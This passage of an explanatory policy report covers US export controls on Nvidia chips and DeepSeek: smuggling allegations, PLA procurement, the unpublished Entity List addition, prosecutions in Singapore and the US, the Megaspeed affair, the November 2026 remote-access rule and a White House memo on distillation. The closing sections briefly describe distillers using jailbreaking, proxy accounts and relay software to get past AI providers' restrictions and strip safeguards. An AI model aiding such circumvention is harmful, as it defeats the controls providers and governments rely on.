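The official said only that DeepSeek had "sought" to use shell companies, and would not say whether it had succeeded. The "access" to H100s that the official described could again include renting them abroad. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s that it obtained after the 2022 ban, though far fewer than 50,000. Their account gives some support to the Select Committee's estimate of 10,000 H100s, the weakest part of its case, but Reuters could not verify the number.

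Nvidia contradicted the official. "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," a spokesman said. Nvidia should know what it sold to DeepSeek and which chips its engineers helped DeepSeek use, but it is much less likely to know about chips that DeepSeek bought through a shell company. Four months later, another Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, acknowledged that the company can't track individual resales of its products, according to a Reuters story in Calcalist.

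DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Asked whether sanctions or new export controls would follow, the official said the State Department had "nothing to announce at this time".

### Military use of an open-weight model

In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, the think tank that Moolenaar later cited, published *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study of the PLA's online procurement platform. The study found dozens of documents from the previous six months with explicit requests for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny fraction of the roughly 4.5 million notices the platform posts in six months (around 25,000 a day), but most of the others presumably had nothing to do with AI.

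Reuters found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The official's much higher figure of 150 counts mentions rather than contracts and includes other parts of the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the official's data, and the Taipei Times (2025) notes that it could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders either.

Even a complete set of records would not show that DeepSeek took part. A tender shows that a military unit wants something, and a contract award shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it, but any contractor can download DeepSeek's weights, install them on its own servers and sell the resulting system to the army without DeepSeek's involvement. Private companies won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau describe. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company in northern China that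 builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei processors.

A military user may need little from DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for 16 H100s to support research using "DeepSeek-70B" and a model from Alibaba. DeepSeek-70B is presumably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Its weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory could easily have run its own copy without contacting DeepSeek.

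The official seems to have anticipated this objection, saying that DeepSeek's support went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models. The official claimed that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, but named none of them. A contract with DeepSeek, a payment to it or a model it had customised for a military customer would be good evidence of willing support. The government may have such evidence, but the published procurement studies do not include any. In his January 2026 letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar wrote that the records "confirm" DeepSeek is a "CCP-aligned AI company", but they are much better evidence of what the army wants than of DeepSeek's loyalties.

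The evidence that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models is fairly strong. McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at CSET, reviewed thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Another, in Anhui Province, wanted a cybersecurity training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". A third request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

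It is less clear how much of this the PLA has working. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent" and quote military researchers who doubt the models' usefulness. Experts at an artillery and air-defence academy thought that R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms, and that V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Police forces have also adopted DeepSeek, mostly for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

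Nvidia's Rizzo said that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products" enabled nothing new, and that restricted chips would be useless to a military without support, software and maintenance. The request for 16 H100s is small, but McFaul and Bresnick's main argument doesn't depend on the PLA owning any Nvidia chips. They argue that Chinese companies train their models on American chips and the army then adopts those models, so better chips for civilian developers eventually lead to better military software. If that is right, the remedy is to restrict computing power for Chinese developers generally. Blacklisting DeepSeek alone would leave the PLA with every model the company has already released, and with those of Alibaba and others.

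### What an Entity List addition would do

The End-User Review Committee generally decides who goes on the Entity List, and BIS then publishes the additions. According to BIS, the Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are the departments of Defense, Energy and State, plus the Treasury where appropriate. The committee must have specific facts that give it "reasonable cause to believe" (BIS, 2025) that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. This is a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the government doesn't have to publish the underlying intelligence.

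The licence requirement then covers many items that suppliers could otherwise ship to China freely. BIS generally applies a presumption of denial to licence applications.

Exporters already needed a licence to send H100s or Blackwells to China, so anyone diverting them to DeepSeek was breaking the law whether or not DeepSeek was on the US Entity List. A listing mainly affects suppliers who obey the law. It would probably have ended the kind of technical help that Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek in 2024. Nvidia told Reuters in June 2025 that it does not support companies on "the U.S. entity lists", and DeepSeek was not on one.

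The Entity List is harder to apply to shell companies. Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* explains that for most of its history the list covered only the organisations it named. Suppliers would still break the rules if they knew that a shell company was buying for a listed one, but checking only the buyer's name would not reveal the connection. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. If BIS listed DeepSeek, this "Affiliates Rule" would cover its subsidiaries, but not a shell company owned on paper by a cooperative outsider. BIS would also need to list High-Flyer by name, because the Select Committee's corporate filings show that it is legally separate from DeepSeek.

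BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after issuing it, which makes frequent updates to the Entity List more important. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) gives the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 because Tenco kept changing its name.

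A listing could have made the most difference to remote access. Renting chips abroad was still lawful in 2025, but Reuters reported in June that this did not apply to companies on a US trade blacklist. If DeepSeek rented the Blackwells it used for V4, a listing in 2025 might have made the rental unlawful before training finished. A listing would have made little legal difference if smugglers brought the chips to China.

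### The addition that Commerce did not publish

On 16 June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025 but that Commerce had not published the addition. Two people familiar with the matter said Commerce was also holding off on listing more than 100 other companies, including the memory-chip maker CXMT. One source said at least 75 were Chinese organisations working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

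Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing, according to one of the two people and others familiar with the matter. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said it used "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List, every day.

If the sources are right, officials from several departments found the case against DeepSeek good enough to act on. This is modest evidence that the government knew more than it had made public, since the committee can act on intelligence that outsiders never see. The approval doesn't show which allegation persuaded the committee. Reuters did not give the month of the decision, so it could have come before or after the State Department official's interview. The State Department has a seat on the committee, so the official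 may have been describing evidence the committee already had.

Reuters' sources said that Commerce had also held off blacklisting Chinese companies that supplied parts for Russian drones found in Poland. A third source said that officials had identified dozens of companies as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and that BIS had not listed them either. The failure to list these sellers matters more for chip diversion than the failure to list DeepSeek, because a supplier would be dealing with the sellers.

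BIS averaged one round of additions every 35 days from 2018 to 2024, according to Koren and Spicher, but later went more than eight months without making any. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Commerce on 29 July that there had been none since 9 October 2025. She refers to "four additions" in 2026 in one of her questions, but this is probably a slip, since elsewhere in the letter she counts four Federal Register notices and no additions.

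DeepSeek almost certainly remained off the list in early December 2026. BIS has not announced a listing since Warren's letter, and the press has not reported one, though blacklisting China's best-known AI developer would have been major news.

Warren also raised a less political explanation, that BIS was failing to do its work. She wrote that Commerce had lost about 20% of its staff, and that the average export licence took 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Staff shortages may well have slowed the preparation of new cases, but they are a poor explanation for DeepSeek's, because the committee had already approved it and BIS only had to publish the result.

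### The H20 and H200 decisions

While the Commerce Department was holding back the Entity List additions, the administration was loosening its controls on Nvidia's older chips. The table lists each decision beside the closest public allegation.

| Date | US decision | Closest allegation | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 becomes public | Select Committee report, 16 April | The decision |
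| July 2025 | Government agrees to renewed H20 sales | State Department official's claims, June | The allegation, but the decision loosened controls |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump approves H200 sales to China | The Information's report on smuggled Blackwells, 10 December | The decision |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS rule allows case-by-case review of H200 licences, with conditions on military use | Moolenaar's letter on Nvidia's help for DeepSeek, 28 January | The decision |

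The H20 restriction, the only decision in the table that tightened controls, came before the Select Committee published its findings on DeepSeek, so those findings could not have encouraged it. DeepSeek's success, which had been public since January 2025, may have done so. The administration later agreed to reopen H20 sales, within weeks of one of its own officials accusing DeepSeek of supporting China's military.

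The H200 decision was a much larger concession than the one on the H20. At 16-bit arithmetic, an H200 is as fast as an H100 and nearly seven times as fast as an H20. The January rule also covered less advanced chips, including the H100. Seven months after the official accused DeepSeek of evading controls to get H100s, exporters could apply to sell them to Chinese companies with some hope of approval, though earlier smuggling remained illegal.

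The rule did address military use. It required a certification that Moolenaar thought no exporter could honestly give. According to his letter, it also barred licensees from transferring the chips to the military or security services, or letting them use the chips remotely. The Jamestown study had come out 11 weeks earlier, so it could have influenced these conditions. But BIS already had a list of military end users and routinely restricted exports to them, so it could have written the conditions without the study.

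None of these decisions guaranteed deliveries. An exporter still had to obtain a licence and find a buyer, and Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips. In late February 2026, 11 weeks after Trump approved H200 sales, the administration had not yet decided whether DeepSeek could buy any. The approvals are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power DeepSeek gained.

### Trade diplomacy or a strategy of dependence

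The administration may have made these choices because it cared more about its truce with Beijing than about the evidence against DeepSeek. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American defence, car and chip companies need, and it had shown that it would retaliate over export controls. After BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, China retaliated, and Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in October. Koren and Spicher write that Commerce afterwards paused export-control actions affecting China and suspended the rule, which would have covered an estimated 20,000 more companies in China alone.

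The two governments have since openly coordinated their restraint. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would extend its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing was implementing an agreement from the latest trade talks, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the American extension to the same truce. The two suspensions end at almost the same time, which also suggests that the extensions are related.

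Events in June 2026 suggest that Kessler's reported fear was reasonable. The Pentagon published an updated list of 188 companies that it considers linked to China's military (Jamison, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, 2026). Nine Republican lawmakers had asked the Pentagon to include DeepSeek (Han, *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi*). Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) names Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and NIO as additions.

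Two weeks later, China banned exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American organisations. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson explicitly tied the ban to the Pentagon's list. The United States hopes that two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, will help reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. Adding more than 100 names to the Entity List, which has much harsher consequences than the Pentagon's list, could have provoked stronger retaliation.

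But the Pentagon's update also shows that the administration was sometimes willing to offend Beijing. The BIS rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026 during the truce, shows this too. The truce made some measures riskier but did not rule them all out.

The other explanation is that selling older chips was a deliberate policy. Its supporters argue that a Chinese company cut off from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which funds Huawei's next chip and gives Chinese engineers a reason to write software for it. They say a company that keeps using Nvidia's chips still depends on a supplier that Washington can control. Nvidia made part of this argument in its reply to the June 2025 allegations, when it said the controls had left China's data-centre market to "competitors such as Huawei". Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor quoted in the Global Times, similarly argues that American restrictions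 push Chinese companies to rely less on US technology, but he draws a different conclusion about who benefits.

The January rule fits this policy fairly well. It opened sales of Hopper chips but kept Blackwells under a presumption of denial, so Chinese buyers would stay a generation behind. The Busan truce does not seem to explain everything, since the administration agreed to renewed H20 sales about three months before the Busan meeting. Earlier trade talks could still have influenced that decision.

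A strategy of keeping China dependent on US chips explains the chip sales better than the decision not to add DeepSeek to the Entity List. The administration could have blacklisted DeepSeek and still sold H200s to other Chinese companies, and Nvidia would have lost only one customer. Listing such a prominent company might have frightened others into switching to Huawei, but that would not explain why Commerce also held back from listing suppliers of parts for Russian drones. Listing them would have had little effect on Chinese demand for Nvidia chips. Diplomacy explains why Commerce held back on all of these companies, and it is the motive Reuters' sources gave.

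The decision not to add DeepSeek to the Entity List was probably diplomatic, whereas the chip sales could have served both purposes. A lack of evidence against DeepSeek doesn't seem to have been the obstacle in either case. Commerce was already choosing not to publish an approved listing by the time The Information and the anonymous official described the smuggled Blackwells, and stronger public evidence about DeepSeek's chips would have done little to reduce the harm from Chinese retaliation.

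## Action against chip diversion in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States

The Commerce Department could act against the trade in diverted chips without adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. On its way to China, a diverted chip passes from a server maker to a buyer in a third country, and often through a data centre or a freight company. Governments can pursue any of these parties, and several did in 2025 and 2026. The press almost immediately linked one of the cases, in Singapore, to DeepSeek.

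### The Singapore server case

On 26 February 2025, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Singapore's police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud. The three were Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia Group, a set of three Singapore companies; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, the group's head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life.

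K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, described the suspected route on 3 March. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the American server makers Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Investigators did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Ten days later prosecutors told a court that the transactions were worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

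Prosecutors charged the men with lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers, which is fraud under Singapore law and carries up to 20 years in prison. They did not accuse the men of breaking US export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs explained in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore does not enforce controls that other countries impose unilaterally. To convict Wei, a court must find that he told a supplier an Aperia company would be the end user and that this was false. The court does not have to identify the real end user, so a conviction might not establish whether the servers went to China.

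The case has since grown to five people and six companies. The table draws on two Straits Times reports titled *Nvidia chips case*, by Chua (2026) and Alkhatib (2026), and on AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

| Defendant | Position | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | Fraud and money laundering (11 charges), including the use of more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds to buy a house |
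| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | Fraud with Wei and Lim; money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | Fraud with Wei and Woon; money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | Telling Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out; fraudulent trading |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi; chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | Acquiring 917 servers that he had reason to believe came from Aperia's fraud (41 charges) |

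Prosecutors say that Wei, Lim and Woon made the false statements between November 2023 and February 2025, and that they also deceived a third supplier, Asus. In November 2023, the United States began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. This would have made a false end user more useful to a Chinese buyer, but the timing does not show that a Chinese buyer was involved.

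Prosecutors charged Shi on 13 November 2026, alleging that his two companies acquired the 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 917 of them could hold about 7,300. Neither the police nor the prosecutors seem to have given a chip count. In March 2025 the authorities would not say whether the servers held restricted chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *S'pore says server fraud involves US$390mil of transactions* (2025). Chua reports that they said the servers "most likely" contained items under US export controls.

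Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux", since the deals had to comply with several countries' rules. US chip rules did change repeatedly in this period, which could explain why a buyer was unsure what it could resell, but this is a weak defense against a charge of lying about who would use the servers. The cases were still pending in mid-November 2026.

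Prosecutors named the suppliers and intermediaries but not DeepSeek in the charges described by Chua, Alkhatib and AsiaOne. The link to DeepSeek came from outside the court, and The Edge Malaysia attributes it to Singapore's media. Bloomberg's *Singapore Charges Three After Probe Into Nvidia Server Fraud* (2025) notes that the charges came weeks after Bloomberg reported on a US investigation. Alkhatib describes that investigation as an inquiry into whether DeepSeek bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore and elsewhere. The Select Committee later presented the prosecution as a case about exports to DeepSeek.

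Shanmugam went further and called the case "unrelated" to speculation about evading US chip controls. He presumably meant that Singapore had opened it independently and under its own law, since the authorities also thought the servers probably contained controlled items. He said the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any government. The publicity about DeepSeek in January 2025 may have prompted the tip or made the police take it more seriously, but nobody has said so, and the tipster's identity and motives are unknown.

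### Malaysia's export permit

The Singapore investigators lost track of the servers in Malaysia, which had no permit requirement specifically for American AI chips leaving the country until its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry introduced one on 14 July 2025. Anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moves them through it, now needs a permit and must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

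The notice period gives officials time to ask where a shipment is going before it leaves. But the rule depends on exporters declaring their chips, so a smuggler who declares a server as ordinary computer equipment avoids it unless customs officers open the box. The rule also applies only to chips that leave the country, so a Malaysian data centre could still rent its chips to a Chinese company without a permit.

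Malaysia's enforcement came under scrutiny in November 2026, in the same weeks as the news that a Blackwell rack Gigabyte had shipped to Malaysia was in Shanghai. On 13 November the ministry responded to the Megaspeed affair, which had become an international scandal that week. It said it was investigating whether chips brought into Malaysia had gone on to other countries, and that Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The ministry did not announce any charges in that statement.

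### Smuggling prosecutions in the United States

American prosecutors can charge people directly with breaking the export controls. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people in Florida with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It alleged that they had exported 400 A100s and had tried to export 50 H200s and servers containing H100s before investigators intervened.

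The Justice Department announced a larger case on 8 December 2025. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in October to charges arising from the export, or attempted export, of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. President Trump approved H200 sales to China on the day of the announcement. His approval weakened the government's argument that these chips were too dangerous to sell, though it did not excuse the earlier shipments.

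The largest case concerns Super Micro, one of the suppliers that the Singapore defendants allegedly deceived. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged one of its co-founders and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They alleged that the conspirators had set up dummy servers to satisfy inspectors after the real ones had gone. If prosecutors prove this, it will weaken Nvidia's objection that the scheme The Information described in its DeepSeek story was "far-fetched", since that scheme also involved moving hardware after it had passed inspection.

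The Justice Department's announcements of these three cases named China as the destination but did not identify DeepSeek as a buyer. This omission is modest evidence at best that DeepSeek was not a buyer. Smuggling cases depend on what the exporter knew and shipped, and prosecutors often do not need to name the final customer, whom they could not arrest in China anyway. Evidence about end users could still come out at a trial.

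### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Renting to Chinese customers was lawful for almost all of this period, but US officials suspected that Megaspeed had also sent some of the chips to China, which would have been diversion. Megaspeed says the press reports about it are "not supported by verifiable evidence" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe*).

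Officials were investigating well before the scandal. In a joint statement that Tang quotes, the Commerce and Justice departments gave this sequence:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, one of the people who then controlled it.
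- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Senator Tom Cotton publicly asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025, according to SWARK Today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). By then, the department had been investigating for about a year and Nvidia had cut the company off, although the public record alone might have suggested that Cotton's letter prompted both actions.

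Singapore had included Megaspeed in the investigation it opened in February 2025. On 12 November 2026, the authorities said they had found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases. They said they had still barred her from returning because she had given the police inaccurate information. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that six other people and Megaspeed remained under investigation.

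Singapore's authorities partly blamed a lack of American help. In 2025 they had asked for information about Super Micro's sales to check against Megaspeed's declarations, but had received little. The Select Committee's leaders had pressed Singapore to crack down on transshipment, but the records it lacked to build a case were in the United States.

The matter became front-page news in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage. Jensen Huang had resigned by 12 November, when Scripps News published *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, apparently at President Trump's urging, Huamani and Madhani (2026) report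 in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence Jensen Huang had broken the law, but he also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls, according to Orton (2026) in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

Several committees in Congress are examining how officials handled the case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from press reports and official documents, summarises the central allegation, which The New York Times attributed to an unnamed Commerce official. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel told the investigators by email that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the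 case. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the matter "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its own work at the Justice Department's request.

Senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide records on both points by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The transfer is weak evidence of interference, because regulators commonly step back when prosecutors open a criminal case, partly to keep the two investigations from conflicting. The email is more troubling if the account is right, because a company whose sales were under investigation would not normally approach the investigators through their boss. But according to the same account, the staff refused and Kessler backed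 them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Lutnick might have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China. Reuters' sources had given a similar reason for Commerce's failure to publish DeepSeek's listing, so Trump's remark makes their account more credible.

Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, presumably the Entity List, on about 23 November, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Publicity very probably explains the timing, since Commerce had been investigating for roughly two years but acted about two weeks after the scandal broke, while the truce with Beijing was still in place. The practical effect may be modest because Nvidia had already cut the company off, though the listing also binds other American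 suppliers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which creates two licence requirements for advanced chips.

The first restriction covers supplying data centres that rent out more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some.

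Under the other requirement, exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. An American cloud company can therefore continue to build in Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor needs one for every purchase. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

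Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must check who their customers are and who indirectly owns or controls those customers. This should make it harder to rent chips through a shell company, though someone fronting for DeepSeek without any formal tie would still be difficult to catch.

Total processing performance is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold corresponds to

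$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{2{,}250 \times 16} = \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333 \text{ chips}$$

Will DePue estimated that DeepSeek used 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells of this class for V4-Flash. If DeepSeek had rented them in one data centre under the new rule, it would have had three to four and a half times the limit. It could not easily have avoided the limit by splitting the work between sites, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results and, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to share work. DeepSeek could still rent 333 B200s without a licence and train for several times as long, or use them for smaller experiments.

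BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show users of online shops and social media, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can also train a language model, so how well the exception works depends on the checks on what the customer is really doing.

Press accounts disagree on when the rule took effect and whom it covers. BIS made it effective on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, although Tang wrote on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately. The 90-day grace period for existing data centres therefore ends on 17 February 2027, and the public can comment until 19 January. Under the official text, coverage depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, and the 90 days are for data centres already serving the affected customers. Johnson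 described the rule as restricting data centres in embargoed countries and said the 90 days were for companies with pending chip sales.

BIS stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The statement looks more like an attempt by BIS to distance itself from the rule than to credit the other agencies, particularly since Bessent had criticised Commerce only days earlier.

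### Bills on remote access and chip tracking

Congress had been trying to close the same gap for longer. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it, but as of mid-November 2026 it had not become law.

The new rule achieves part of what Lawler wanted, but less directly. BIS kept its position that renting out computing power is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. It instead controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing power. It is arguable whether the rule covers a data centre that has owned its chips for years and only changes customers, because that may not involve any export or transfer. A statute could settle the question, and a later administration could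 not withdraw it as easily as a rule.

Tang lists three other proposals before the Senate. One would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and another would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The third would ask Commerce to track AI chips to stop anyone moving them to unauthorised places, which is also the aim of the Chip Security Act. Tracking would complement the customer checks in the remote-access rule, because a chip's location does not show who is using it.

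### What prompted these measures

The US investigation reported in early 2025 was explicitly about DeepSeek. The State Department official who accused DeepSeek that June of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia may have been drawing on it. The other measures had different stated grounds. Prosecutors in Singapore allege false statements to server makers, American prosecutors are pursuing cases over particular shipments, and the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed because it suspected the company of diverting chips. In the summary and opening explanation of the remote-access rule, BIS refers to the risk that Chinese developers will use rented chips to train models that help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks, but it names no Chinese company.

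DeepSeek may still have influenced the rule indirectly. Its success gave supporters of tighter controls their best-known example, and both the Select Committee and the State Department official had raised its possible use of rented chips. But many Chinese developers rented chips abroad, so BIS would have had reason to close the gap even without DeepSeek.

The Megaspeed scandal cannot explain the substance of the rule either. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported on 31 August, more than two months before the scandal, that officials were considering such limits, and a 132-page rule takes time to write. The scandal probably explains why the administration released the rule when it did. Trump left for Asia the day it came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping there, which would ordinarily have been a reason to wait.

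The public evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips had not become much stronger by November 2026, but Nvidia's chief executive, the Commerce Secretary and the head of BIS all faced questions from Congress about their own conduct. The accusations against DeepSeek had put much less pressure on them, because the alleged wrongdoer was a company in Hangzhou that no congressional committee could summon.

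## US government action on distillation and the allegations against Moonshot AI

American AI companies can close accounts used for distillation, but they have no realistic way to punish a developer in China. OpenAI and Anthropic took their complaints to Congress and the public in February 2026. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments and agencies a memo on "adversarial distillation". Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the companies' complaints.

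Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaking, which means prompting a model so that it ignores its restrictions. His description closely resembles Anthropic's February report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kratsios attributed his claims to information held by the US government, but that information may have come largely from the companies.

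He wrote that distillers' models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). He also repeated the companies' argument that distillers can strip out safeguards.

Kratsios objected to "surreptitious, unauthorized" distillation rather than to the technique itself, and in July he said that legitimate distillation was fair but covert theft was not. On this view, whether a developer does wrong by training on another model's outputs depends on whether the model's owner agreed and whether the developer hid what it was doing.

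The memo contained four commitments, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes. The administration would:

- tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, including the tactics and the actors involved
- help the companies coordinate their defences
- develop best practices with them for detecting and stopping distillation
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

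The first three would help the companies defend themselves. Only the fourth could lead to a penalty, and it did not commit the administration to any specific action. Kratsios named no company in the memo, although the State Department reportedly named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax the next day when it told US diplomats to warn other governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that one reason for restraint was that President Trump was due to visit Beijing in mid-May and might not want to upset Xi Jinping (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

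### Why distillers are hard to pick out

A House committee had described the market for proxy accounts a week before the memo. Its investigators found open-source "relay" software that sends a Chinese user's request to an American model through an account that appears to comply with the provider's rules. GitHub users had copied and modified two of these tools about 11,000 times. The committee said businesses built on such tools served Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities. On the shopping site Taobao, the top listings for access to Claude showed 50,000 transactions.

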